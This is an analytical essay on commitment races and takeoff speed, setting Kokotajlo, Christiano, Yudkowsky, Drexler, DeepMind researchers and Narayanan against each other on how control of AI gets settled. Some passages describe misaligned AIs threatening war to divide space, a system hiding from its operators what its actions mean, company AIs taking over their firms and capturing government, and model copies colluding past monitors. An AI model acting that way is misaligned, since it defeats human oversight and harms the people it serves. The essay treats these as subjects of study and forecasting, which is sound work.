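# The AI transition as many small bargains: the arguments, the evidence and the effect on aggressive commitment

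## One confrontation or many bargains: the question and its terms

The transition to advanced AI is the period in which AI systems match and then exceed people at most kinds of work, from law and medicine to weapons design and AI research. During this period, somebody has to settle who owns the systems, who may use them and for what, and who can switch them off. Companies, governments, workers and customers want different answers, and some of the AI systems may too. Writers tend to picture the settlement either as a single confrontation whose outcome determines everything after it, or as a long series of contracts, regulations and market decisions that gradually establish who controls AI.

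*What happens when superhuman AIs compete for control*, a fictional scenario from early 2026, describes the confrontation in detail. Its author worked with the AI Futures Project, researcher Daniel Kokotajlo's forecasting group. By December 2027 in the story, three AI systems hold most of the power that matters. Elara-3 serves the United States. Agent-4 and Deep-2 pursue goals of their own, and have gained enough influence over other countries' weapons to threaten a catastrophic war. In the deal the three systems negotiate, Deep-2 gets 50 percent of the resources of space, Agent-4 gets 25 percent, and Elara-3 keeps 25 percent for the United States and its allies. They then design a fourth AI to enforce the split, which nobody ever renegotiates.

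The contract that American screenwriters approved with the Hollywood studios in April 2026 is an example of the other kind. The vote was 4,282 to 456, according to their union, the Writers Guild of America (WGA (2026)). The contract expires on 1 May 2030, and terms from the 2023 contract stand unless the new one amends them. Screen Daily reports that it keeps the 2023 protections on AI and adds a modest one. Studios that license scripts for training generative AI must notify the guild in writing, and the guild can ask to discuss payment. If that proves too weak, the writers can seek stronger terms in 2030. Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* describes an even smaller bargain, a three-year agreement covering seven employees of a Washington bookshop, under which AI may enhance their work but not replace it.

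Neither contract involves the most capable AI systems, so the two provide little evidence about who will control those systems. They do illustrate an incremental transition, in which many small bargains among many actors settle who controls AI. Whether the transition happens this way or through one great confrontation matters for how parties act now, because a party that expects a single confrontation has a reason to make irreversible commitments beforehand.

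### Commitment and the game of Chicken

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) defines a commitment as an actor binding itself to a course of action so that it can't back out, or would lose something by doing so. The commitment is credible if others believe the actor will follow through. The game of Chicken shows why an actor might want fewer options. Two drivers head straight at each other. A driver who swerves loses face, and if neither swerves, they crash. The points below follow a teaching example from San José State University, except that each driver loses 10 points in a crash, because crashing has to be worse than losing face. Each cell gives A's points first.

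| | B swerves | B drives straight |
|---|---|---|
| **A swerves** | 1, 1 | 0, 5 |
| **A drives straight** | 5, 0 | −10, −10 |

If A expects B to drive straight, A should swerve and get 0 instead of −10. If A expects B to swerve, A should drive straight and get 5 instead of 1. The same goes for B. So there are two stable outcomes in which both drivers make a definite choice, and in each, one drives straight and the other swerves. (In a third, each driver drives straight at random with probability 2/7, and they crash about 8 percent of the time.) The payoffs in the table favour neither driver.

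Now A pulls out the steering wheel and throws it out of the window. Collins, in *Strategic moves and commitment*, uses this move to show how a commitment selects one of the two outcomes. B must now choose between 0 for swerving and −10 for crashing, so B swerves, and A gets 5 points by giving up the option to swerve. This works only if B sees A throw the wheel while B can still steer. If B doesn't see it, A has only lost the ability to avoid a crash, and if both drivers throw out their wheels at the same time, both lose 10.

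In an aggressive commitment, like A's, a party binds itself to a demand or a threat, so that the other side must yield or suffer a costly conflict. Many commitments are not aggressive. Hammond and colleagues give the example of an AI system that becomes more trustworthy because it can credibly commit to erasing private information. But they call the ability to make credible commitments dual-use. Ransomware, for instance, becomes more effective when the hacker can credibly promise to restore the data after payment.

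### The race to commit first

In a commitment race, each party gains by committing before the others, and so commits too early. Kokotajlo (2019) set out this worry for advanced AI in *The Commitment Races problem*, a post he labelled "Strong claims vaguely stated and weakly held."

Kokotajlo's argument concerns consequentialists, agents that choose entirely by the expected consequences of their actions and ignore history. If a threat leaves such an agent with two bad options, it takes the less bad one, even if somebody created the situation out of malice. He therefore calls consequentialists cowards. He also calls them bullies, because they will threaten anyone who seems likely to give in and unlikely to retaliate. When two of them meet, the one that has already committed itself can largely dictate what the other does. "Already" here means by the time the other agent learns of the commitment,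 which need not match the order of events in clock time.

Kokotajlo grants that such agents also have a good reason to wait, since they could learn more and choose a wiser commitment. But waiting benefits all the agents, while committing first benefits only the agent that does it. He compares the situation to the centipede game, in which two players take turns either letting a pot of money grow or grabbing the larger share, and each has a motive to grab it one turn before the other would.

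Haste matters because rash commitments can conflict. Kokotajlo imagines two AI systems that each resolve, after a little thought, to punish bullies severely. One counts it as bullying to demand more than the Nash bargaining solution, the split that maximises the product of the two sides' gains. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives each side the same fraction of the most it could have hoped for. Both rules sound fair and they often agree, but suppose there are 100 units to divide and the system using the Nash rule has no use for more than 50. The Nash rule gives each system 50, while the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives that system about 33 and the other about 67, two thirds of the maximum in each case. If each has committed to the rule that favours it, their demands add up to about 117. Each regards the other as the bully, neither can back down, and they go to war over a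 disagreement they might have resolved by talking first.

One objection is that an intelligent system would not be foolish enough to commit too early. Kokotajlo replies that the pressure to commit early affects agents before they have become wise, and that even systems wiser than people could make mistakes nobody has anticipated. Another objection is that threats and costly fights are fairly rare among people today. He replies that a software agent could bind itself for life by altering its code, which people cannot do, and could more easily prove that it had done so. Some AI systems may also be hard to retaliate against, or may not believe that they live among other powerful agents who would exploit a show of weakness. He adds that people do fight and make threats, especially where there is no authority over them. A third objection is that any system gullible enough to accept the argument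 for committing before others do would accept other silly arguments too, and so be harmless. Kokotajlo hopes this is true but would not count on it.

These arguments are about idealised agents. Companies and governments care about history at least some of the time, and how closely AI systems will resemble Kokotajlo's consequentialists is an empirical question. He claimed only that the stakes justified much more thought, not that disaster was the default outcome.

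An April 2025 reply, *Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence), disputes the time pressure. An agent only has to commit before it looks at the other side's commitment, so it can take its time and choose a moderate demand with a measured penalty attached. Suppose two agents each commit to taking 51 percent of a pie. Each also commits to destroying whatever the other takes above 49 percent, plus another half a point for every point by which its own share falls short of 51. Each penalty increases the other, but the increases shrink until both agents end up with 47 percent. Together they lose 6 percent of the pie, far less than in an all-out war. Within days, the author noticed a possibly fatal flaw. An agent can sometimes do better by making an exception and yielding to an opponent who became immovable without knowing about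 the exception, and then being immovable wins again. The narrower claim that well-designed penalties can keep a small collision small still holds.

### Where the shape of the transition comes in

Kokotajlo's post concedes that in most ordinary circumstances the stakes are low enough for reputation to dominate. Reputation is what later counterparts infer about a party from its earlier conduct. For example, even a coward will refuse to give a schoolyard bully lunch money if doing so would invite much more bullying later.

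Whether a child should give in to a bully depends on how many more demands the child expects and how bad the threatened harm is. Suppose lunch costs $5, a beating is as bad as losing $40, and 100 school days remain. A child who expects never to see the bully again should pay. A child who expects the same demand every day after giving in once stands to lose $500, and does better to take the beating if one refusal ends the demands. Economists call the weight of expected later dealings in a present decision the shadow of the future, and here it is enough to make refusing the better choice. If the beating were as bad as losing $600, the child should pay, because a reputation for refusing could save at most $500.

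That last case is a decisive encounter, a single bargain whose stakes exceed the value of all later dealings. Kokotajlo's worry applies most strongly to such encounters, or where reputation is weak for another reason, such as when no later counterparts would learn what happened. The incremental view, which has three main versions, denies that such encounters will be common. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, expects continuous takeoff, meaning AI progress without large jumps, so that a slightly weaker system precedes each new one, though progress may still be very fast. In Eric Drexler's model of comprehensive AI services, general capability comes from many bounded services rather than one agent. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue for gradual diffusion, in which AI changes society only as fast as organisations adopt it, which is slower than the pace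 of invention.

Even if one of them is right, commitment races won't necessarily go away. A single decisive encounter could do the damage, so it may not be enough for such encounters to be uncommon. The incentive to commit early also depends on what the parties expect, so a government that wrongly believes a final showdown is coming has the same motive to bind itself as one that is right. Kokotajlo also thinks that first movers can sometimes dominate even where dealings repeat and reputation is strong. He cites the folk theorem, a result in game theory that repeated play can sustain a very wide range of outcomes, including lopsided ones. Formal models of reputation give more detail on when it restrains a hard bargainer and when it rewards one.

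### Continuity, parity and revisable stakes

The incremental view is often presented as a set of linked claims. Kokotajlo paraphrases a version he had heard several times, in which progress will be continuous, so many projects will share in it, so none will pull far ahead, and coalitions will check whichever is in front. This treats three questions as one: whether progress is continuous, whether there are many actors of comparable power, and whether the parties can divide the stakes and revise their bargains later.

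Continuous progress can still be fast. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares AI progress to the face of Mount Everest, which is steep even though each point is barely higher than the one a millimetre away. Tom Davidson, the researcher whose model the comparison describes, predicted that AI would take about three years to go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to being able to do all of them. Much of the expected speed comes from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems.

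Continuity does not guarantee parity either. In *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, Kokotajlo (2019) accepted for the sake of argument that the future would be like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. He still put the chance at 30 percent or more that one project would gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning the ability to dominate all other actors if it chose to. A lead here is the time by which one developer is ahead of the next. Kokotajlo argued that since the Industrial Revolution, a 30-year lead would have let a great power conquer the rest of the world, given that the best fleets of 1850 were obsolete by 1860. If change were 10 to 100 times faster, a lead of between four months and three years might be enough.

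Kokotajlo later withdrew a key step. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, he says he had confused leads in ideas with leads in time. If two identical cars accelerate down a slip road three seconds apart, the distance between them grows, but the gap in time stays at three seconds. A developer's lead in ideas can grow in the same way while its lead in time stays constant. If most of the leader's progress comes from published research, which helps its rivals equally, its lead in time shrinks. So a continuous takeoff tends to preserve parity to the extent that developers share the sources of progress. Kokotajlo still thought that doing 30 percent of the relevant research at the outset would probably be enough for a single company to gain a decisive advantage. Parity can also exist without continuity. If a laboratory stumbled on an enormous breakthrough and published it the same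 day, its rivals would be about as strong relative to it as before.

Parity doesn't make the stakes revisable. In the scenario where AI systems carve up space, the three American companies start 2027 within a month of one another, and the story still ends in one permanent bargain. The stakes are perfectly divisible, into a half and two quarters, but the parties have no prospect of renegotiating because of a looming power shift, a change in what each could secure by fighting instead of agreeing. Agent-4 and Deep-2 expect to fall behind as American computing power grows, so they want a deal while they can still make threats, enforced by something that will last after they weaken. By contrast, the seven booksellers in the bookshop contract have far less power than the companies that build AI, but their agreement runs out in three years and they can then ask for different terms.

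A gradual transition among many actors might depend on one very large bargain. *AI 2040*, a scenario that Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project published in July 2026 as a recommendation, has superintelligence arriving in 2040 instead of 2030 because the American and Chinese governments intervene. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan calls for a verified slowdown, with several companies in several countries scaling up slowly. Many small bargains could follow, but the two governments would first have to reach a major agreement.

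## Arguments from how AI is developed: continuous takeoff and AI services

### Christiano's case for continuous takeoff

Paul Christiano's 2018 essay *Takeoff speeds* makes the best-known case for continuous takeoff. A worse version of a machine is usually easier to build than a better one, so before anybody builds an extraordinarily capable AI system, somebody will probably build one that is slightly less capable. Christiano argues that this weaker system would affect economic growth and military power almost as much, so much of the transformation would happen before the stronger system arrived. The same reasoning applies to the system before it, and so on back to systems that are merely useful, which means the world would already be in upheaval when the extraordinary system appeared.

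Competition gives developers a reason to build weaker systems first. Suppose investors would pay a certain sum to train a system that could take over the world. Christiano argues that six months earlier, it would almost certainly have been worth spending half that sum on a system that could only transform the world, since its owner would have earned six months of enormous profits. He thinks the history of technology mostly fits this pattern, with nuclear weapons as the biggest exception. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* traces the dispute to a 2008 debate in which the economist Robin Hanson argued that AI would arrive gradually, like the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions, with each invention making others possible.

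Christiano proposed a test based on world output to separate his view from the alternative. He predicts that output will double over a complete four-year period before the first one-year period in which it doubles. At 3 percent growth a year, output takes about 23 years to double. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 percent a year, and doubling in one year takes 100 percent. The test is whether growth passes through the rates in between or, as Christiano describes the opposing view, goes from 3 percent a year to 3,000 percent without passing through 30. He called his prediction "slow takeoff", which is slightly misleading. He expects AI to have a large impact sooner than his opponents do, because he thinks systems that come before superintelligence will have that impact.

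*A slow takeoff might still look fast* points out that the economy can fail the test even if AI improves smoothly, because AI may have little economic effect until shortly before it dominates the economy. Suppose AI produces $50 billion of a $100 trillion world economy, and its output grows tenfold every year while everything else grows by 3 percent. After three years AI produces $50 trillion, and total output has risen by about 59 percent. In the fourth year total output nearly quadruples. No four-year doubling came first, although AI's output grew at a constant rate. If AI's output had only doubled each year, the economy would have passed the test easily. So the test partly measures how fast AI grows, as well as whether it jumps.

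World output may also be a poor guide to bargaining power. In *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, Kokotajlo says he has come to focus on points of no return, and he has argued elsewhere that AI could cause one well before economic growth speeds up.

The objection Christiano takes most seriously compares humans with chimpanzees. Their brains are similar, but only humans can build nuclear power stations. If AI follows the same pattern, the last system before the breakthrough will be about as useful as a chimpanzee, and the breakthrough will look sudden. Christiano replies that evolution selected for individual survival and reproduction, not for making chimpanzees useful at science or engineering. The ability of human groups to outcompete everything else was close to a side effect. The traits evolution selects for may change gradually while other abilities change abruptly. AI developers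 aim directly at usefulness, so he expects it to rise more steadily. If general reasoning is very helpful, they will also build it in early, while their systems are still weak in other ways.

On this view, many parties do the bargaining. AI companies negotiate with customers over prices, with chip makers over supply, and with governments over what they may sell and to whom, and they renegotiate with each generation of systems. None of them has to settle the whole future at once, but it is less certain how often they can revise their terms. Tom Davidson forecasts that AI will go from being able to do 20 percent of human jobs to all of them in three years. If he is right, a three-year contract signed at the start of that period would come up for renewal only at the end of it. According to Astral Codex Ten, he expects significantly superhuman systems within another year.

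### Yudkowsky's objections

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher who debated Hanson in 2008, went through the essay section by section in a written debate (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). He doesn't dispute that every system has a slightly worse predecessor, but he argues that the predecessor may have much less effect. He points out that a year before Bitcoin, nobody had a cryptocurrency with 95 percent of its ideas and 10 percent of its transactions, and that the Wright brothers didn't first build an aeroplane that flew 80 percent slower.

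Sometimes the threshold lies in the AI system's circumstances. Yudkowsky imagines a system that can hide from its operators 95 percent of what its actions mean. It has a reason to avoid suspicious actions, since it would probably get caught. A system that can hide everything lacks that reason, so it behaves quite differently, even though it may be only slightly more capable and may come only hours later. This matters for commitment too, because a weak party that expects to become strong may give no sign of what it will demand.

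Yudkowsky accepts that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for usefulness, but he points out that natural selection turned an ape that could do a few things into one that could do almost anything by adding relatively few genes. He concludes that some small design changes bring many abilities at once. AI developers might find such a change before their earlier systems have changed the economy. Christiano's reply explains why usefulness might rise smoothly when people aim for it, but it doesn't rule out these jumps, and Yudkowsky thinks the essay treats smoothness as the default without arguing for it.

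On recursive self-improvement, Christiano had written that before there is AI that is great at improving itself, there will be AI that is mediocre at it. Yudkowsky objects with an analogy to a nuclear chain reaction. In a pile of uranium, a tiny difference in the number of new neutrons each neutron produces has a huge effect on the output. If there are a million neutrons at the start and each produces 0.999 others on average, about 45 remain after 10,000 generations, compared with about 22 billion if each produces 1.001.

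Christiano answers that AI will cross the threshold and overtake human researchers when it contributes about as much as they do, and that AI progress will still be running at roughly its ordinary speed at that point. He suggests that AI might make the whole field twice as fast, then twice as fast again after six months, and again after three. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doublings take two years in total, which is extremely fast but not overnight. Christiano adds that if the final system could improve itself explosively in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month and would have taken off first.

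The nuclear chain reaction shows that smooth causes can have abrupt effects. The effect is more abrupt when each generation of the reaction is shorter, and in a pile of uranium a generation lasts a fraction of a second. The equivalent in AI research is a round of improvement, which involves experiments and training runs. If those keep taking weeks or months, other parties will have time to react after the threshold is crossed. They may not have time if AI systems learn to improve without experiments and training runs.

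Yudkowsky also argues that regulation and bureaucracy limit how much new technology speeds up the economy. He says that scientists can design a vaccine in a day and the rest of the delay is bureaucratic, and that builders who could put up cheaper houses often can't get permission. He thinks moderately clever AI would run into the same barriers, so he expects growth to stay near its usual rate until a system can bypass them altogether, at which point he expects everybody to die. He therefore argued that Christiano's four-year doubling would not happen before such a system arrived. Christiano replied that some countries would surely allow new factories, power lines and data centres even if others refused.

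They also disagreed about precedents. Yudkowsky cited AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that broke the trend in computer Go. Christiano thought it was less of a break than it looked, and that such leaps happen when a field moves from individual programmers to a large laboratory. He expected developers to have invested trillions of dollars by the time AI matters most, leaving few easy gains. He conceded that he would move towards Yudkowsky's view if cumulative spending on AI research jumped from $100 billion to $1 trillion in a single year. He also thought a sudden takeoff very likely if people refused to use AI to speed up AI research and then one day changed their minds. A pause that only some developers observe, or that ends abruptly, could produce such a jump.

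Christiano and Yudkowsky struggled to find a bet that would settle their disagreement. They considered the income from Codex, a coding model OpenAI had released that year, which Christiano expected to start below $10 million and then perhaps double annually. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised by either stagnation or a massive leap. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND drafted mainly by language models, reports that such disagreements are common. People with similar training in the same organisation often draw very different conclusions about timelines and risk from the same data.

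If Yudkowsky is right, there is little bargaining over control of AI. Developers negotiate with regulators and investors over products, but the final outcome depends only on an encounter between humanity and a system that doesn't need humanity's agreement.

### Hoarded discoveries and the lead of a single project

One project might pull away from the rest even if no system ever makes a leap. Kokotajlo's 2019 argument for this starts with military history. He applies the chess rating system to countries at war. In chess, a player rated 400 points above another wins about 90 percent of the time. By his rough estimate, Germany in 1939 stood 400 points above the entire world of 1910. He thinks that several times in the last 300 years, one country could have conquered the whole world as it was 30 years earlier. One reader replied that German tanks would have run out of fuel in 1910 because the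 industry of the time couldn't have supplied them. An advantage in weapons may therefore be worth less when everything they depend on lags behind.

If change is 10 to 100 times faster than in the Industrial Revolution, the 30-year lead shrinks to between 0.3 and 3 years. Kokotajlo sketches a future in which the leading company's lead narrows from one year to six months. He equates those six months with 15 to 150 years of industrial-era progress, but by his own multiples they equal 5 to 50 years. They equal at least 30 years only if change is at least 60 times faster.

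Kokotajlo built a simple model to show that a project can get so far ahead without inventing more than everybody else combined. Each project makes discoveries at its own rate, and either publishes them or hoards them. It can use everything it has hoarded and everything anybody has published. Suppose nine projects each publish ten discoveries a year, while a tenth makes twelve and keeps them all secret. After two years, each of the nine can use 180 discoveries and the tenth can use 204. The tenth project's lead grows every year, even though it makes less than 12 percent of the discoveries. If having more ideas also speeds up research, the lead grows faster still.

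Kokotajlo later corrected his argument to distinguish a lead in ideas from a lead in time. The same example illustrates the difference. At 90 published discoveries a year, the nine will need a little over three months to reach 204. If every project works ten times as fast, the leader's 24 secrets will keep it ahead for less than ten days. Speeding up everyone's research equally shortens the lead a project needs, but it also shortens the lead it already has by the same factor. According to *Review of Soft Takeoff Can Still Lead to DSA*, a leader that makes only a small share of all discoveries would find it almost as hard to keep a three-year lead throughout the takeoff as to stretch a three-year lead to 30 years during the twentieth century.

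So the argument now depends on one project doing a large share of the research, or on something else that widens its lead. Kokotajlo suggests that the leading project may attract the best researchers and the most investment, get more data from its users, and lobby for regulations that hold back its competitors. Whether the leaders' current leads are large or growing is an empirical question.

Leaks would make it harder for any developer to hoard its AI technology. Britain passed laws to keep its early industrial technology at home, but spies and entrepreneurs smuggled out blueprints and expertise. Kokotajlo answers that one company is easier to secure than a whole economy. He also expects leaks to become only a little more frequent than they are now, because they depend on people and institutions that won't speed up along with the research. He notes that the Soviet Union had spies inside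 the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, and still didn't test its own bomb until four years after the United States. But the bomb may be a poor comparison, because the Soviet Union had to build reactors and factories before it could use what it had stolen, whereas a thief with enough computers could run a stolen AI model almost immediately.

Secrecy is also expensive, because a secret project can't sell its innovations. When Kokotajlo wrote, DeepMind was losing about a billion dollars a year for its parent company, and he thought a leading project could survive on such support for five years. Christiano and other readers doubted this. In an economy growing as fast as the argument assumes, projects that sold their technology could reinvest the proceeds, and a patron who went without profits for a few years would soon be poor by comparison. Kokotajlo granted part of this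 and suggested that a government could support a secret project by taxing the growth. A company might also keep its methods secret and still earn money by selling the use of its system, as Google does with its search engine.

Weaker projects could instead form a coalition and withhold their discoveries from the leader. Kokotajlo thinks this would be harder than a trade embargo, because AI research depends on a small number of talented people talking face to face. He also expects a large coalition to leak more to the leader than the leader leaks to it. If the coalition succeeded, he says, it would be another project with a decisive strategic advantage. He is right if a coalition counts as a single project, but the result would be very different from one company's victory. It would be closer to the incremental transition, because the members would have to agree on how to divide what they had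 won and might need to revise the agreement as their relative strength changed.

By 2021 Christiano's and Kokotajlo's views were fairly close. Christiano accepted that a major country could pull ahead and then win a war easily, and that this might happen over shorter and shorter periods as progress accelerated, but he doubted that a company could do the same. Kokotajlo replied that he pictured a company taking over the American government through lobbying and activism that advanced AI made more effective, and had never pictured one fighting it. He usually assumed that the company's own AI systems had already taken over the company.

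In this version the leading project bargains with everyone it still needs, such as its investors and the government that could nationalise it. Its rivals bargain over access to its discoveries, and they have a strong reason to demand terms early, since a threat that would work today may not work once the lead has grown. A gradual takeoff with an expanding lead could therefore make early, aggressive commitments more attractive to those falling behind.

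### Drexler's AI services

Christiano and Kokotajlo argue mostly about the pace of progress and how it is distributed. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) questions what developers will build. Discussions of advanced AI had usually assumed a single system that behaves like a rational agent pursuing its goals. Drexler starts instead from the tasks people want done, such as translating texts, designing proteins and driving cars, and calls each of these a service. In his account, general intelligence could consist of a collection of services that covers almost every task.

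Translation is Drexler's standard example. A translation system takes in a text, returns a text and is finished. Deep knowledge of chemistry, history and psychology might help it translate better, but if developers train it for quality and efficiency, it will apply that knowledge only to translating. Preserving itself or acquiring resources would waste computing time without improving the translation. The task is bounded, meaning that it calls for a limited result using limited resources and time, and Drexler argues that a system can be superhuman at a bounded task without acting strategically.

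The collection is open-ended because one of its services is to develop new ones. If a customer wants something that nobody offers, some AI systems interpret the request and suggest designs, while others build and test the product. The finished product, such as an aerospace design tool, does not need to contain these systems or be able to develop AI itself.

Drexler argues that recursive self-improvement would happen in the same piecemeal way. If AI can gradually automate all human tasks, it can gradually automate the tasks of AI research, such as devising training algorithms, building benchmarks, searching for better network designs and laying out chips. Different tools can take over different tasks, and each improvement in one tool speeds up work on the others. Progress could become explosively fast without any system rewriting itself, because the feedback loop would run through the whole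 field. People could supervise the applications without slowing the basic research.

This is why Drexler regards open-ended agents as optional. Anyone able to build a system that transforms itself into whatever it needs to be could more easily use the same techniques to build services. The services would provide the same benefits as the agent, so there would be little incentive to accept the agent's risks. Somebody might still build one, but he argues that by then the rest of the world could have highly capable security services to contain it.

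In the comprehensive AI services model, people and organisations bargain with each other over AI services. A hospital negotiates the price of a diagnostic service, and a government decides who may buy one that designs viruses. The services have no stake in the outcome, but their owners do, and Drexler says that organisations using AI services would naturally pursue power and resources. A general with superb planning services can still commit to a reckless threat. The model also does not guarantee many owners. Drexler considers it compatible with both strong and weak centralisation, and grants that accelerating progress could concentrate capabilities in a few hands.

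Drexler had imagined specialised systems for specialised jobs, but a single large language model can translate, write code and answer medical questions. In 2023 he still thought that his abstract model fitted reality quite well. Companies adapt general models to particular roles through extra training and instructions, which has made specialised services easier to produce. But he said that language models had significantly, though not decisively, weakened his argument that packing every ability into one agent would be needlessly complex. He also thought that general agents might be easier to build than he had expected, and that somebody would probably build them even though services had made them less valuable. He knew of no persuasive argument for preferring a powerful unitary agent, and attributed the continuing interest in such agents to inertia, the habit of thinking of AI as a person,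 and bragging rights.

A better explanation may be that customers want agents. A firm whose staff must direct a dozen services and approve every step will be slower than a competitor that hands over whole projects, and it will also have to pay the staff. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) describes rapid growth in systems that act on their users' behalf. Drexler has a partial answer. His services include agents with bounded tasks, such as booking a trip or repairing a program. He also distinguishes tactical decisions, where speed can be critical, from strategic ones, where leaders have time to compare proposals and will want to keep their authority. His answer is weaker when customers want an agent to run a business for years, because gathering resources and staying in operation would help with that task, and a reputation for never backing down in negotiations might too. We can't tell from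 the structure of AI research how many customers will want such agents or how many governments will allow them.

### Markets of trading agents

In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) adapt Drexler's idea to centre on agents. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do any task people routinely do, and suggest that it may first appear as a patchwork of agents, none of which has general intelligence alone. Like a company, the group can do a job that no member could do alone. To produce a financial report, for example, one agent could have a second search for news and company filings, a third extract the figures and a fourth write code to analyse the trends, and then put together the summary itself.

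The case for expecting a patchwork is mainly economic. The most capable model is too expensive for the vast majority of tasks, so businesses often choose a cheaper one that is good enough. Even if the best models became much cheaper, a specialised one might still cost slightly less. Tomašev and colleagues therefore expect a market of many specialised agents, along with systems that direct each task to the right one. Their other evidence was that individual agents had uneven skills and couldn't complete long tasks. This evidence is already dated, since agents now often finish software jobs that would take a skilled person a day or more. The cost argument still applies to a very capable agent, as long as using specialists saves more than it costs to hire and coordinate them.

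Common standards for communication between agents would make it cheaper for them to find and hire one another. If these costs stay high, the network of agents will stay sparse and general capability will arrive later. If they fall almost to zero, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it. The network might also become generally intelligent quite suddenly, when someone introduces a better way to divide work among existing agents. Its capability would then jump even though its components had improved gradually, and this possibility weakens the argument from the services model to continuous takeoff.

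In this world the agents themselves bargain over who does which task and at what price. Their users set the objectives, at least at first. Each transaction is small and most are repeatable, so an agent that cheats or makes extortionate demands can lose later business if others can identify it. But there may be fewer independent parties than agents. Tomašev and colleagues note that many agents could be copies of one underlying model, which makes it easier for them to cooperate. A million copies that tend to reach the same decisions might behave more like one very large negotiator than a million small ones. They also warn of collusion, and of stable clusters of agents that could turn into what they call "intelligence cores".

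Tomašev and colleagues propose four layers of protection: the design of the market, the safety of each agent, monitoring, and regulation. Agents would trade in an environment cut off from the open internet and the financial system, and people would check their outputs before they affected the outside world. The layers work best when they fail for unrelated reasons. If each layer misses one in ten dangerous events and the failures are independent, only one event in 10,000 gets past all four. If all four miss the same events, one in ten gets through. A flaw shared by every copy of a popular model could cause the layers to fail together in this way.

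Someone would also have to impose such a market. *Virtual Agent Economies* classifies agent economies by whether somebody designed them and by how open they are to the human economy. In an unplanned and fully open one, which the paper treats as the default, AI agents take part in the existing economy. Separating them from it would require companies and governments to reach an agreement, while the default requires none.

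Sébastien Krier, who co-wrote *Distributional AGI Safety*, makes a more hopeful proposal in his essay *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025). He suggests that AI agents could make small bargains cheap to negotiate. The economist Ronald Coase pointed out that if negotiation cost nothing and everyone's rights were clear, people could settle problems such as noise and pollution by paying one another. In practice, negotiation often costs more than the agreement is worth.

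Suppose a delivery depot could earn an extra $10,000 a month by working at night. It has 100 neighbours, each of whom would put up with the noise for $50, and it needs the consent of all of them. A deal would leave a surplus of $5,000. If reaching an agreement with each household takes $60 worth of everybody's time, the talks cost $6,000 and the deal isn't worth pursuing. If AI agents can reach each agreement for $1, the talks cost $100, and both the depot and its neighbours can gain. The parties here are ordinary people and businesses, whose agents bargain over the everyday side effects of what others do. Many matters that now go to a regulator, or that nobody deals with, could be settled by private agreement.

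Somebody would still have to decide whether the depot must pay for making noise or the neighbours must pay for quiet, and enforce the decision. People would also still be tempted to commit early, even when negotiating is easy. If two households instruct their agents to accept nothing below $3,000 each, the demands total $10,900 and the deal collapses. The agents may make this worse if people find it easier to believe that a program won't back down than that a neighbour won't. But the collapse costs the parties about $5,000 a month in total, and they can try again the next month.

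## Studies of adoption: the case for gradual diffusion

### From invention to use

Christiano and Kokotajlo disagree about how evenly AI will improve, but both expect better systems to bring their owners wealth and power fairly quickly. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think this leaves out most of the work of adoption. They first made their case in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades and with people and organisations staying in control of it.

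They divide the path from the laboratory to society into stages that move at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models, innovation turns those methods into products, and diffusion spreads the products through the economy. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a keynote to machine-learning researchers, Narayanan splits diffusion into early adoption and adaptation, and uses software as his example. Language models improve quickly, and companies build coding agents around them. Programmers then learn by trial and error how to get dependable software out of the agents. Adaptation might mean that firms write software tailored to each team instead of buying it. He thinks this last stage takes decades and has hardly begun.

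Each stage has its own limits. A firm can hand over part of its work to a product that gets 70 percent of cases right if the product always succeeds on the same kinds of case, but if it fails at random, somebody has to check every answer. Narayanan's team compared models released over roughly two years and found that accuracy rose sharply while reliability rose by only five or ten percentage points. A hospital that adopts even a reliable product has to fit it into its records system, train its staff and settle who pays for mistakes. A new drug may need 10 to 15 years of trials with thousands of patients, however quickly an AI system designed it.

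People can exercise control at each of these points. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, argue that AI does good or harm when somebody deploys it, so those who decide on deployment have leverage even without influence over the laboratories. An insurer can refuse to cover a diagnostic system, a professional body can insist on a doctor's signature, and a regulator can withdraw approval. Each decision concerns one use of AI, and the parties can usually revisit it, so the transition would be very incremental.

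Gradual diffusion would also remove one motive for aggressive commitment. Narayanan argues that the first country to reach a capability milestone will not collect the economic rewards just by getting there first, because they depend on all the later work. A government that believes him has little reason to threaten its rivals before they reach the milestone.

### Electricity in factories

Before electricity, a single large steam engine drove a whole factory through gears and belts. In Narayanan's account, factory owners first replaced the steam plant with an electric one and changed nothing else, and they gained little. The benefit came from giving each machine its own motor, which was possible because wires can carry power to any spot on the floor. Owners could then arrange the machines in the order of the work instead of around the belts. Narayanan says this way of working took 40 years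 to develop and also required new methods of training and hiring and new labour laws.

The economic historian Paul David compared the spread of electric power with that of computers in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). Electric motors supplied less than 5 percent of the mechanical power in American factories in 1899 and a little over half by about 1920. The delay may have been reasonable. An owner with a working steam engine had already paid for it, and replacing only the engine saved some fuel at best. The large gains required a new layout, often a new building, and managers who knew how to run it.

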